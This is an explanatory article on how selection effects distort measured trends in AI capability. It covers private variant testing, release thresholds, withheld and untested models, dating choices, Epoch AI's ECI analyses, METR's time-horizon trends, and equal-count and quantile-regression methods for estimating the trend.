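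In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason. Restarting the count at release for every privately tested model would remove the part of the score that came from picking a lucky variant, but an analyst would still need the number of variants to judge how much of a trend came from developers testing more of them. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for this number and for a record of how they fixed the set of candidates before seeing any results. They caution that a declared number alone does not prove that the developer fixed the set in advance.

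## How do unreleased and untested models distort a trend over time?

A developer that tests many private variants of a model still releases one of them, but developers also abandon whole models or keep them for internal use, and those models never appear on a public plot. Other models are released but not tested enough to place on a trend. The plotted models are therefore a selected sample of those that developers trained, and the slope through them is wrong if the selection becomes stricter or looser over time.

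### The average of the models that pass

Suppose a developer releases a model only if it scores above a threshold t. If all trained models have normally distributed scores with mean μ and SD σ, the released ones follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below t cut off. Its mean is

μ + σ × λ(a), where a = (t − μ) / σ and λ(a) = φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of a, which equals the share of models that the developer releases. With a threshold at the mean, the developer releases half the models, and they average 0.80 SDs above the mean of all models. With a threshold one SD higher, the developer releases 16%, and they average 1.53 SDs above the mean of all models.

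In the following example the true mean rises by 6 points a year and the SD is 6 points.

| Year | Mean of all trained models | Share scoring above 56 | Mean of models above 56 | Mean of models below 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16% | 59.2 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 56 | 50% | 60.8 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 62 | 84% | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| 4 | 68 | 98% | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| Slope per year | 6.0 | | 3.0 | 4.4 |

With a fixed release threshold of 56, the average released model improves by 3.0 points a year, half the true rate. The developer releases the top sixth of its models in the first year and nearly all of them in the fourth, so the early averages are far too high and the late ones are about right. The yearly gains are 1.6, 2.9 and 4.6 points, so an analyst would see progress accelerating even though the true rate is constant.

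If the release threshold stays fixed, each point of true progress raises the average score of released models by 1 − λ(a) × (λ(a) − a) points. This is 0.20 when 16% of models pass, 0.36 when half pass and 0.89 when 98% pass. The same expression gives the variance of released models' scores as a fraction of the variance of all models' scores. Unusually similar scores among early releases can therefore be a sign that the early slope is too flat.

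If the threshold had risen by 6 points a year along with the mean, the same share of models would have passed every year. All the points would be too high by the same amount, so the slope would be correct.

### A threshold that follows the best model

A fixed release threshold makes sense for a product that has to reach a certain quality before anyone can use it. But customers who already have a good model will compare a new one with the best available, so developers have a reason to hold back models that don't beat it.

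Suppose the scores of the models developers train always follow the same distribution, with a mean of 50 and an SD of 6. The first release scores 50, and developers release a later model only if it beats the previous release. If each release gets exactly its expected score, the first five score 50, 54.8, 58.2, 61.0 and 63.3. At one release a year, the fitted line rises by 3.3 points a year, even though the models developers train have not improved.

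Developers would need to train more and more models to keep this up. On average, it takes 2 attempts to produce the second release, 4.7 for the third, 11.6 for the fourth and 29.4 for the fifth, because new records become rarer when the distribution of scores doesn't change. Annual releases would therefore require roughly two and a half times as many attempts each year as the year before. Outsiders who don't know the number of attempts can't rule this out from the released scores alone, though selection models, covered in a later section, are designed to estimate what is missing.

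Few developers apply such a strict rule to everything they release. GPT-5 nano scored far below the record when OpenAI released it, but it was cheap. The threshold probably applies mostly within a size or price class, so truncation matters more for a trend through flagship models than for one through all releases.

### Holding back the strongest models

Developers sometimes withhold a model because it is too capable to release safely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until it has better misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests.

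Withholding the strongest models cuts off the upper end of the distribution. In the last column of the table, the developer withholds every model that scores 68 or more, and the slope falls from 6.0 to 4.4 points a year. The yearly gains shrink from 5.7 to 4.6 to 2.9 points, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. In practice, the developer may release these models once the safeguards are ready, in which case they appear on the plot too late.

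### Which released models get tested

Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier, so a model that nobody expects to do well may never have the four benchmark results that the ECI requires.

Evaluators' preference for stronger models raises the average score of the tested models, and the effect grows if releases multiply faster than testing capacity. If there is capacity to test 20 models a year while annual releases grow from 40 to 100, evaluators who always picked the strongest would test the top half at first and the top fifth later. With an SD of 6 points across releases, the tested average would go from 4.8 to 8.4 points above the average release, adding 3.6 points to the apparent progress. But evaluators have to choose before they know the results. If their expectations correlate with the scores at 0.5, the addition is 1.8 points.

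Untested models distort a trend in best scores less than a trend in average scores, as long as evaluators recognise the best models. The trend would still leave out strong models from unknown developers, and it would leave out more of them early on if early evaluators knew the field less well than later ones.

Another of the index's rules can exclude the strongest models. For its separate ratings in mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI requires a score between 5% and 95%, after rescaling, on at least two benchmarks in the subject. The rule avoids noisy ratings, but a model that scores above 95% on almost every mathematics test gets no mathematics rating until harder tests are available. If that takes months, the trend in mathematics stalls just when models have improved the most.

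### Which scores developers report

A developer that publishes results for its own model also chooses which benchmarks to include. Suppose it runs ten, and the model's results scatter around its general level with an SD of 4 points. The five best results average 0.74 SDs above that level, so reporting only those overstates it by 3.0 points, even if every score is correct. For example, a model that is better at programming than at mathematics will look more capable overall than it is if only the programming results are public.

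Epoch AI reduces this bias by including results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether the scores are good or bad. In the example, adding five such results to the five selected ones would halve the exaggeration to 1.5 points, and adding fifteen would reduce it to 0.7. The ECI is not a simple average, so the actual reduction depends on how much weight each benchmark carries. Some bias always remains, and the reduction is uneven if some periods have more independent results than others.

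Reporting every outcome also does not correct for models that developers optimised for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models for this reason, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If optimised models make up a growing share of the tested models, the average would rise even without an improvement in general ability. Independent testing cannot correct for models that were never released, because leaderboards and outside evaluators usually have no access to them.

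### Release dates and training dates

A model can be dated by when its developers finish training it, start using it internally, or release it, and these dates can be months apart. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026.

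A constant delay moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a delay that changes over time bends the line. In this invented example, capability rises by exactly 14 points a year when models are dated by the end of training.

| Model | Capability | Month training ended | Release month if the delay grows from 2 to 8 months | Release month if the delay shrinks from 8 to 2 months |
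|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 137 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 144 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| D | 151 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| E | 158 | 24 | 32 | 26 |
| Rise per year from C to E | | 14 | 9.3 | 28 |

The delay is constant from model A to model C, and all three sets of dates give 14 points a year. After that, a growing delay makes progress seem a third slower, and a shrinking delay makes it seem twice as fast. If the delay grows by g years per year, the slope by release date is the true slope divided by 1 + g. In the table, the delay changes by six months over one year of training dates, so g is 0.5 or −0.5.

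The doubling cannot last, because a delay cannot fall below zero. Growing delays are harder to rule out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that US regulation may be heading towards longer safety testing before public release, and notes that this wouldn't slow capability growth. A trend plotted by release date would still flatten while the delays grew, then return to its old slope once they stopped growing.

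The right date to assign a model depends on the question. Release dates show when the public could use a capability. The end of training is better for measuring the pace of research, and the date of first internal use matters for finding out when a model began to help build its successors.

Models that share a name can also be misdated. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved model under the same name in October. An analyst who dates the October model's scores to June places the improvement four months too early.

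Late testing creates a similar mismatch, because a score depends partly on the tools used with the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as the joint product of the model, its settings, the scaffold and the grading method. Suppose four models come out a year apart, the models themselves improve by 5 points a year, and better scaffolds add another 3 points a year. If evaluators test each model on release, they might get 50, 58, 66 and 74, a slope of 8 points a year. If they test the first model only in the fourth year, with that year's scaffold, it scores 59, and the slope drops to 5.3. Retesting all four with the newest scaffold would give a slope of 5, provided the old models can use it as well as the new ones. The 8 is a meaningful rate for complete systems and the 5 is a meaningful rate for models, but the 5.3 describes neither.

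### Anthropic's unreleased models

Outsiders can seldom compare a trend through released models with one that also includes unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, saw benchmark scores for internal models, and measured progress in AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

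The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the unreleased models by the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also identified a much older model, Unreleased 2022.

METR compared AECI growth before and after October 2025 and got a figure of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae reports that this is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with that model) because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but that the internal models rule this out.

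The multiples are easier to judge in points. A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, which gives a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year for a line fitted to eight of the company's frontier models up to Opus 4.6. That fit extends a few months past October 2025, so it is only a rough stand-in for METR's earlier rate. Using that slope, 1.7 times is about 23 points a year, 1.9 times is about 26, and the confidence interval is about 20 to 38.

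Adding the unreleased models therefore changed the estimate by much less than its uncertainty. A slope fitted over a short period is sensitive to the last points. With five models spread evenly over a year, a 3-point error in the newest model's score changes the slope by 2.4 points a year, almost the whole difference between the two estimates.

Other choices affected the estimate more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), alternative analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The release filter could also contribute, because METR's special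 access covered only Anthropic. If other developers' models entered the comparison only after release, their latest progress would be missing.

Unreleased models also have no release date, so a chart may date them by the end of training while dating released models by release. This puts the newest points too early relative to the rest. If scores rise 13.6 points a year and release comes four months after training ends, an unreleased model exactly on the old trend would appear 4.5 points above it. Dating every model by the end of training avoids this.

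Models 2, 3 and 4 are recent models that progressed far enough to have benchmark scores, so they also do not represent everything that Anthropic trained. Including them corrects for the delay before release, but any models that failed before being benchmarked would still be missing.

METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how an incomplete public record can affect safety decisions. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

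Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Selective reporting usually favours the developer's model, but these redactions protect the methods behind the acceleration, and outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence would support a figure above or below 1.9.

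### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Developers can track progress without benchmarks or releases by publishing pretraining loss, the training loss a model reaches by the end of its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026 and proposed using loss to set common limits on development. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A developer could report the loss of every model it pretrains, including those it abandons, and the trend would then not depend on which models it releases or on the choice of benchmarks.

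The drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of Kaplan's figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while loss barely moved. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI, so a trend in loss would rank the two models' capabilities in the wrong order.

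Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5.) This also makes "the end of training" ambiguous. If the three models came from a single pretraining run, dating them by the end of that run would give all three the same date, and a 10-point gain would appear to have taken no time.

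## How much does the choice of summary matter in published trends?

In the two best-known trends, replacing the best scores with typical ones changes the measured rate by less than a factor of two. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the best ECI score rose by 15 points and the median by 10. For METR's time horizon, a line fitted to all tested models is about as steep as one fitted only to models that set records. Less visible choices, such as where a trend starts and which tasks a benchmark contains, can change the measured rate just as much.

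### A break in April 2024

One Epoch AI analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the running maximum, which left 17 points, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, ECI points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
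| Slope after the break, ECI points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 149 models at random from the original 149, allowing repeats, then finding the new running maximum and refitting the lines. Each draw has a 37% chance of leaving out any given model, so record-setters often drop out and the runner-up takes their place. The interval for the ratio stays above 1, which supports the speed-up, but the date of the break is uncertain by well over a year. The best score in a resample can never exceed the best score in the original data, so the bootstrap cannot show how much higher the frontier would have been if developers had released more models.

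Epoch AI also compared the two lines with a single straight line, using criteria that penalise extra parameters. Across 2,000 resampled sets of frontier points, the two lines did better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on a stricter one. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would also be steeper later on.

The slope before the break depends on only six of the 17 points, four of which date from December 2021 to March 2022. These early scores are very uncertain. The first model, DeepMind's Gopher, scores 104, with a 90% interval from 82 to 110.

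One of the 17 records probably has the wrong date. The analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a release date in May 2024 and a score of 132.3. Epoch AI's later data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. With the September date, the model would not have set a record, because o1-mini had already scored higher, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take its place among the 17. With that change, and the break kept in April 2024, the slope is 8.0 before the break and 15.9 after it. The error therefore made the acceleration look slightly smaller.

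### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the analysis with newer models and replaced the break with two separate trends. The frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. Each group has its own records, so a model can enter the non-reasoning trend without having the highest score overall. Five of the ten non-reasoning record-setters did this, including GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 in February 2025 after o1 had scored 142.7 the previous December.

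An ordinary regression on the published scores reproduces the two slopes as 14.2 (90% interval 13.1 to 15.3) and 6.4 (4.2 to 8.6). These intervals reflect only the scatter around each line, not errors in the scores themselves. Epoch AI's own method also accounts for those errors by refitting both lines to 500 bootstrap versions of the index.

The reasoning trend hardly depends on any single model. Leaving out each of its 13 record-setters in turn gives slopes between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year. The non-reasoning trend depends heavily on GPT-4. Leaving it out raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, whereas leaving out any other model changes the slope by less than 0.6. Without GPT-4, the reasoning frontier rises 1.3 times as fast as the non-reasoning one, instead of 2.2 times.

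GPT-4 has this much influence because it came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next record-setter, and scored about 3 points above the fitted line. The other nine record-setters appeared between February 2024 and February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no other model has led the index for as long as GPT-4. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

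There is a good case for including GPT-4, since leaving it out would hide a year in which the best score barely moved. But the trend of 6 points a year then averages that nearly flat year with a year in which the score rose about 11 points, so it doesn't show how fast non-reasoning models were improving when the first reasoning models appeared. The larger difference between the two trends partly reflects the difference between 2023 and the years since.

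### Four ways to prepare the same records

A fit to record-setters gives GPT-4's year at the top a single point, the same as a record that lasted two weeks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether such choices affect its conclusions by preparing the data in four ways:

- Record-setters: each record-setting model is one point.
- Named releases: the points are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, whether or not they set a record.
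- Daily maximum: every day counts as a point, with the best score reached so far.
- Daily interpolation: every day counts as a point, but the score rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

Daily interpolation corrects for the effect of release frequency on the daily maximum. Suppose developers' best internal models improve by a steady 12 points a year. If they release one model a year, the best public score stays flat between releases and lags the best internal score by 6 points on average. With monthly releases, the average lag is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the average public score by 5.5 points, even if the underlying pace stayed the same. Interpolation removes this effect because a straight line between two releases matches steady progress exactly, however far apart the releases are.

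When a fit gives each model equal weight, periods with many releases also influence it more, because they contribute more points. Epoch AI therefore measured prediction errors per day as well as per release.

The following recalculation applies three of the preparations to the September scores. It leaves out named releases because they require a judgement about which variants are minor.

| Preparation | Non-reasoning, points a year | Reasoning, points a year | Ratio |
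|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Daily maximum | 5.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Daily interpolation | 5.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 |

The slope for reasoning models varies by less than a point. The daily methods give GPT-4's long lead its full weight, which lowers the slope for non-reasoning models and makes the acceleration look larger.

The April report found that its main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data. It compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and measuring how well the curve predicted the following months. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the trend best. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as the other.

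The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on these conditions, but notes that the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In this report, the choice of benchmark affected the answer more than data preparation did.

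All four preparations follow leading models, though. Three use only records, and the fourth uses the main releases of three leading companies. Their agreement is good evidence that the frontier sped up, but not much evidence about the typical release.

### The best and the typical release

The next table also uses the September scores, directly comparing the best and the typical release among all models in the index released in the first half of 2025 or the first half of 2026. The figures are recalculated from Epoch AI's data; Epoch AI did not publish them itself.

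| Summary | January to June 2025 (33 models) | January to June 2026 (41 models) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 147.51 | 162.48 | 14.97 |
| Mean of the top five | 146.29 | 159.83 | 13.54 |
| Mean | 138.78 | 150.62 | 11.84 |
| Median | 139.64 | 149.37 | 9.73 |

The average release date falls in early April in both years, so each rise is close to a yearly rate. The maximum rose about one and a half times as much as the median.

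The gap between the maximum and the mean widened by 3.1 points, and little of this comes from the larger number of models. If scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum is 2.08 SDs above the mean with 33 models and 2.17 with 41. With an SD of about 5.2 points, that difference adds about half a point to the gap. The SD also grew from 5.1 to 5.3 points, which adds another 0.4.

The remaining 2.2 points could easily be chance. If the scores in each half-year were random draws from a normal distribution, the change in the gap would have a standard deviation of more than 3 points. But the mix of models also changed in a way that held back the mean and the median.

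Judging by the models' names, an influx of small models is an unlikely explanation, since those called mini, nano, Flash, Lite or Small fell from 12 of the 33 models in 2025 to 6 of the 41 in 2026. The mix of developers changed more. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for 5 of the models in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Their average score was close to that of the other developers in early 2025 but about 4 points lower a year later.

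Among developers outside China, the mean rose by 13.6 points and the median by 14.6, almost as much as the maximum. The mean for Chinese developers rose by 9.9 points. These groups are small, particularly the five Chinese models from 2025. Still, most of the difference between 10 and 15 points a year seems to come from which models an analyst counts as typical, rather than from the best models improving faster than their direct competitors.

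### Small records and a summer without any

Some of the records in the reasoning trend are too small to be convincing. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 0.45 points more than o3, and its 90% interval runs from 146.0 to 151.3. GPT-5 Pro exceeded GPT-5 by 0.29 points. Eleven of the reasoning models that broke an earlier reasoning record have published intervals, and only four of those intervals lie entirely above the previous record. Different models share some of their errors, so this comparison somewhat understates the evidence for the other seven.

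Doubtful records have little effect on the slope as long as they lie near the trend line. Leaving out o3-pro changes the slope by about 0.02 points a year. Doubtful records have more effect on the apparent time between records. The 13 reasoning records are 53 days apart on average, but 64 days apart without o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro.

A trend fitted only to record-setting models doesn't reflect periods without a new record. The reasoning trend ends on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48. The September data include 20 later releases, up to 13 August, but none beat that score. Claude Opus 5 came closest with 161.59. Extended to 13 August, the trend line reaches 164.48, 2.0 points above the best score of any model.

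The 65 days since Claude Fable 5 were the longest wait for a new record since March 2025, though only four days longer than the wait for GPT-5 Pro. They are not strong evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record on 13 August runs from 161.2 to 169.9, so a model only slightly better than Claude Fable 5 would still have fitted the trend. Including those 65 days in a fit to the daily maximum lowers the slope only from 14.7 to 14.6 points a year.

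Typical scores kept rising during the same weeks. The 17 models released between 1 July and 13 August averaged 155.1, 4.4 points above the average for the first half of the year. The average release dates of the two groups are only three and a half months apart. The share of Chinese models fell again, but this does not explain the rise, because the average would have risen by 4.6 points with the shares held at their earlier level. An analyst who looked only at the best score would have seen a pause and missed that the rest of the field was catching up quickly.

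Evidence from later in the year does not point to a slowdown either, at least at Anthropic. METR studied the company's models, including unreleased ones up to October, and estimated that its recent progress was about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the speedup partly reflects a low baseline, just as GPT-4's long lead lowers the non-reasoning slope.

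### METR's doubling time

METR also fits its main trend to record-setting models. Kwa and colleagues used 11 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. By the end of 2025, METR had measured 33 models, of which 17 had set a record.

In early 2026, METR recalculated the trend with its enlarged set of tasks. The new figures rest on 14 re-estimated models, including 11 record-setters.

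| Period | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of 131 days since 2023 is the best guide to the recent pace in these results, because it has an uncertainty interval and uses the new tasks throughout. METR describes the change from 165 days as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% faster growth.

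The 33 original horizons can be used to test how much it matters to fit only the record-setters. Refitting the record-setters since 2023, with GPT-4o dated to its May 2024 announcement, gives a doubling time of 166 days, almost the same as METR's 165. Adding the 16 other models METR had tested from that period shortens it to 158 days, because of two weak Qwen models from 2024. Without those two, the doubling time is 171 days.

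A line through all 30 models is about as steep as the line through the record-setters. It is lower, as expected, with horizons about a third shorter at the same date. The 30 models are not a random sample of all releases, so the slope could differ for the models METR never measured.

Kwa and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the choice of models by resampling the models 10,000 times. Each time, they recorded when the trend would reach a horizon of one month of human work. Most of the uncertainty in that date came from the limited numbers of tasks and runs, not from the limited number of models. They had much less confidence in the trend since 2024, which rested on only six models.

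*Think Fast* (2026) reports a similar test for a related measure, the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Removing any one model left the doubling time consistent with the main estimate. Removing GPT-3.5 had the largest effect, lengthening the doubling time considerably but also widening its interval. As with GPT-4 in the ECI, an early model far from the others in time had the most influence on the slope.

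The choice of tasks affected METR's trend more than the choice of models did. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes the faster trend to these shifts, which make the line steeper by lowering early points and raising late ones.

### How much the newest record can move the line

The newest record is often the least certain point on METR's chart, because few tasks are hard enough to show the best model's limits. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the previous leader's, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

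In a research note, METR examined how much this estimate depends on the method of analysis. The standard method fits a curve that assumes near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the curve becomes too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can only improve the model's results. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. A rough correction for errors in the human task times gave 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the 12-hour estimate.

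In the note, most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models and had smaller effects on most older ones. METR's standard method may therefore make the trend slightly too steep, even if it counts every run.

The effect on a long trend is modest. In the recalculated fit to record-setters since 2023, lowering the last record by 36% lengthens the doubling time from 166 to 172 days. A claim that progress has sped up in the past few months is much more sensitive to such a change, because it may depend on the model that set the last record.

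### Does METR add only likely record-setters?

Some critics argue that METR adds a model to its chart only when it expects the model to advance the frontier. They say this selection, together with the assumed shape of the success curve, makes steady exponential growth almost inevitable.

The first part of the criticism does not match METR's choice of models. METR tested Qwen2-72B, which had a time horizon of 2 minutes when the record was 9 minutes, and gpt-oss-120b, which had a time horizon of 42 minutes when the record was nearly two hours. It has also missed strong models. In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 was a strong candidate for a record because it had scored higher on the ECI than any model released before its launch day.

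METR says it has limited capacity and that readers should not treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but sometimes tests models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Once a model is public, METR publishes any estimate it is confident in, whether or not the model set a record.

The second part of the criticism is mistaken because keeping only record-setters guarantees a rising line, but not a straight one. It does not determine the size of each increase or the time between records, and a constant doubling time depends on both. Nguyen and Fithian note that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the exponential growth is an observed result and not a product of the statistical model.

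The criticism applies more strongly to the newer version of the chart. Record-setters made up 17 of the 33 models in the original data, but 11 of the 14 that METR re-estimated. Because only three of the re-estimated models were not record-setters, repeating the comparison between record-setters and all tested models on the new tasks would not give a precise result.

Measurements of the strongest models also have a problem that averaging over more models would not fix. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, a longer measured horizon may reflect the shortage of long tasks more than the model's ability.

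## Which methods estimate the trend without rewarding the number of attempts?

A trend estimate does not reward the number of attempts if testing more models of the same kind makes it more precise but leaves its expected value unchanged. The mean and the median meet this condition, but they don't describe the strongest models. To track those, an analyst can use the same level of selection throughout, such as the best of five models or the top tenth. Luck in the winning scores and models missing from the data need separate corrections.

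### The best of the same number of models

An equal-count comparison estimates how well the best of m models from each band would score, using the same m for every band. The analyst sets m no higher than the number of models in the smallest band, then applies the expected-best formula for repeated runs to the models in each band.

In the earlier example with 5, 20 and 100 models per band, the true mean rose by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the highest score in each band rose by 9. The expected best score among five models is 57, 62 and 67 in the three bands, which gives the correct slope of 5.

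The smallest band limits the precision. With m = 5, the estimate for the band of five models is its highest score, which has a standard error of 4.0 points if the scores have an SD of 6. Choosing m = 3 lowers the standard error to 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the mean.

The method equalises only the number of models in the data, so if a developer tests 50 private variants and publishes one, they count as one model. It also counts 50 public versions of the same base model as 50 models. An analyst can avoid this by drawing m base models at random, picking one version of each, and recording the highest score, then repeating the draw many times and averaging the results.

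Noise can also differ even when the counts are equal. If evaluators run each small model once but average 16 runs for each large model, luck inflates the best small models' scores more, which makes the trend line too flat.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share p of the models should not exceed. It uses every model and needs no bands. If a model scores r points above the curve (or below it, when r is negative), its pinball loss is

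loss = max(p × r, (p − 1) × r).

The fitted curve is the one with the smallest total loss. With p = 0.5, a point above the curve adds as much to the loss as one equally far below it, so the curve estimates the median. With p = 0.98, a point above adds 49 times as much as one equally far below, which moves the curve up towards the best models.

The five models in the invented data from the first section had mean scores of 44, 50, 55, 58 and 63. The table gives the total loss for different heights of a flat line.

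| Height of the line | Loss with p = 0.5 | Loss with p = 0.7 | Loss with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| 55 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 58 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| 63 | 22.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The lowest losses are at 55, 58 and 63. For p = 0.7 and a height of 58, the three lower models contribute 0.3 × (14 + 8 + 3) = 7.5 and the top model contributes 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

For a trend in compute, the flat line becomes a curve. Zhang and colleagues use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can rise but never fall:

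boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × z),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and σ is the same function as in the ECI formula. The floor is y₀, the ceiling is y₀ + L, and b controls the steepness. Suppose the floor is 25%, the ceiling is 85%, b is 1.5 and the midpoint is at 10^23 FLOP. The boundary is then 36% at 10^22 FLOP, 55% at 10^23, 74% at 10^24 and 82% at 10^25. The last tenfold increase adds only 8 points, so a single slope would misdescribe this curve.

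Zhang and colleagues also round off the corner of the pinball loss at r = 0, which makes it easier to minimise. This raises the boundary slightly. If the scores at each compute level are normal with an SD of 6 points, their setting would put the 0.98 quantile about 2 points too high. If the spread is constant, the shift is the same at every compute level, so it would not affect the slope.

### Testing the boundary on later models

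An analyst can check a fitted quantile against new models. If the boundary is the 0.98 quantile, 98% of new models should score at or below it. The coverage error is the actual share minus the intended share. If 46 of 50 newer models in a band score at or below the boundary, coverage is 92% and the error is −6 percentage points. A negative error means that newer models exceed the old boundary more often than intended. A line through maxima can't be tested this way, because nobody can say what share of future models should lie above it.

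Zhang and colleagues divided the Open LLM Leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each through March 2025. They fitted the 0.98 boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. Averaged over six benchmarks, the sigmoid's error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve.

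An error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models should exceed the boundary, but chance would produce some of it. In a band of 50 models, even the true 0.98 quantile would miss the intended coverage by about 1.5 points on average.

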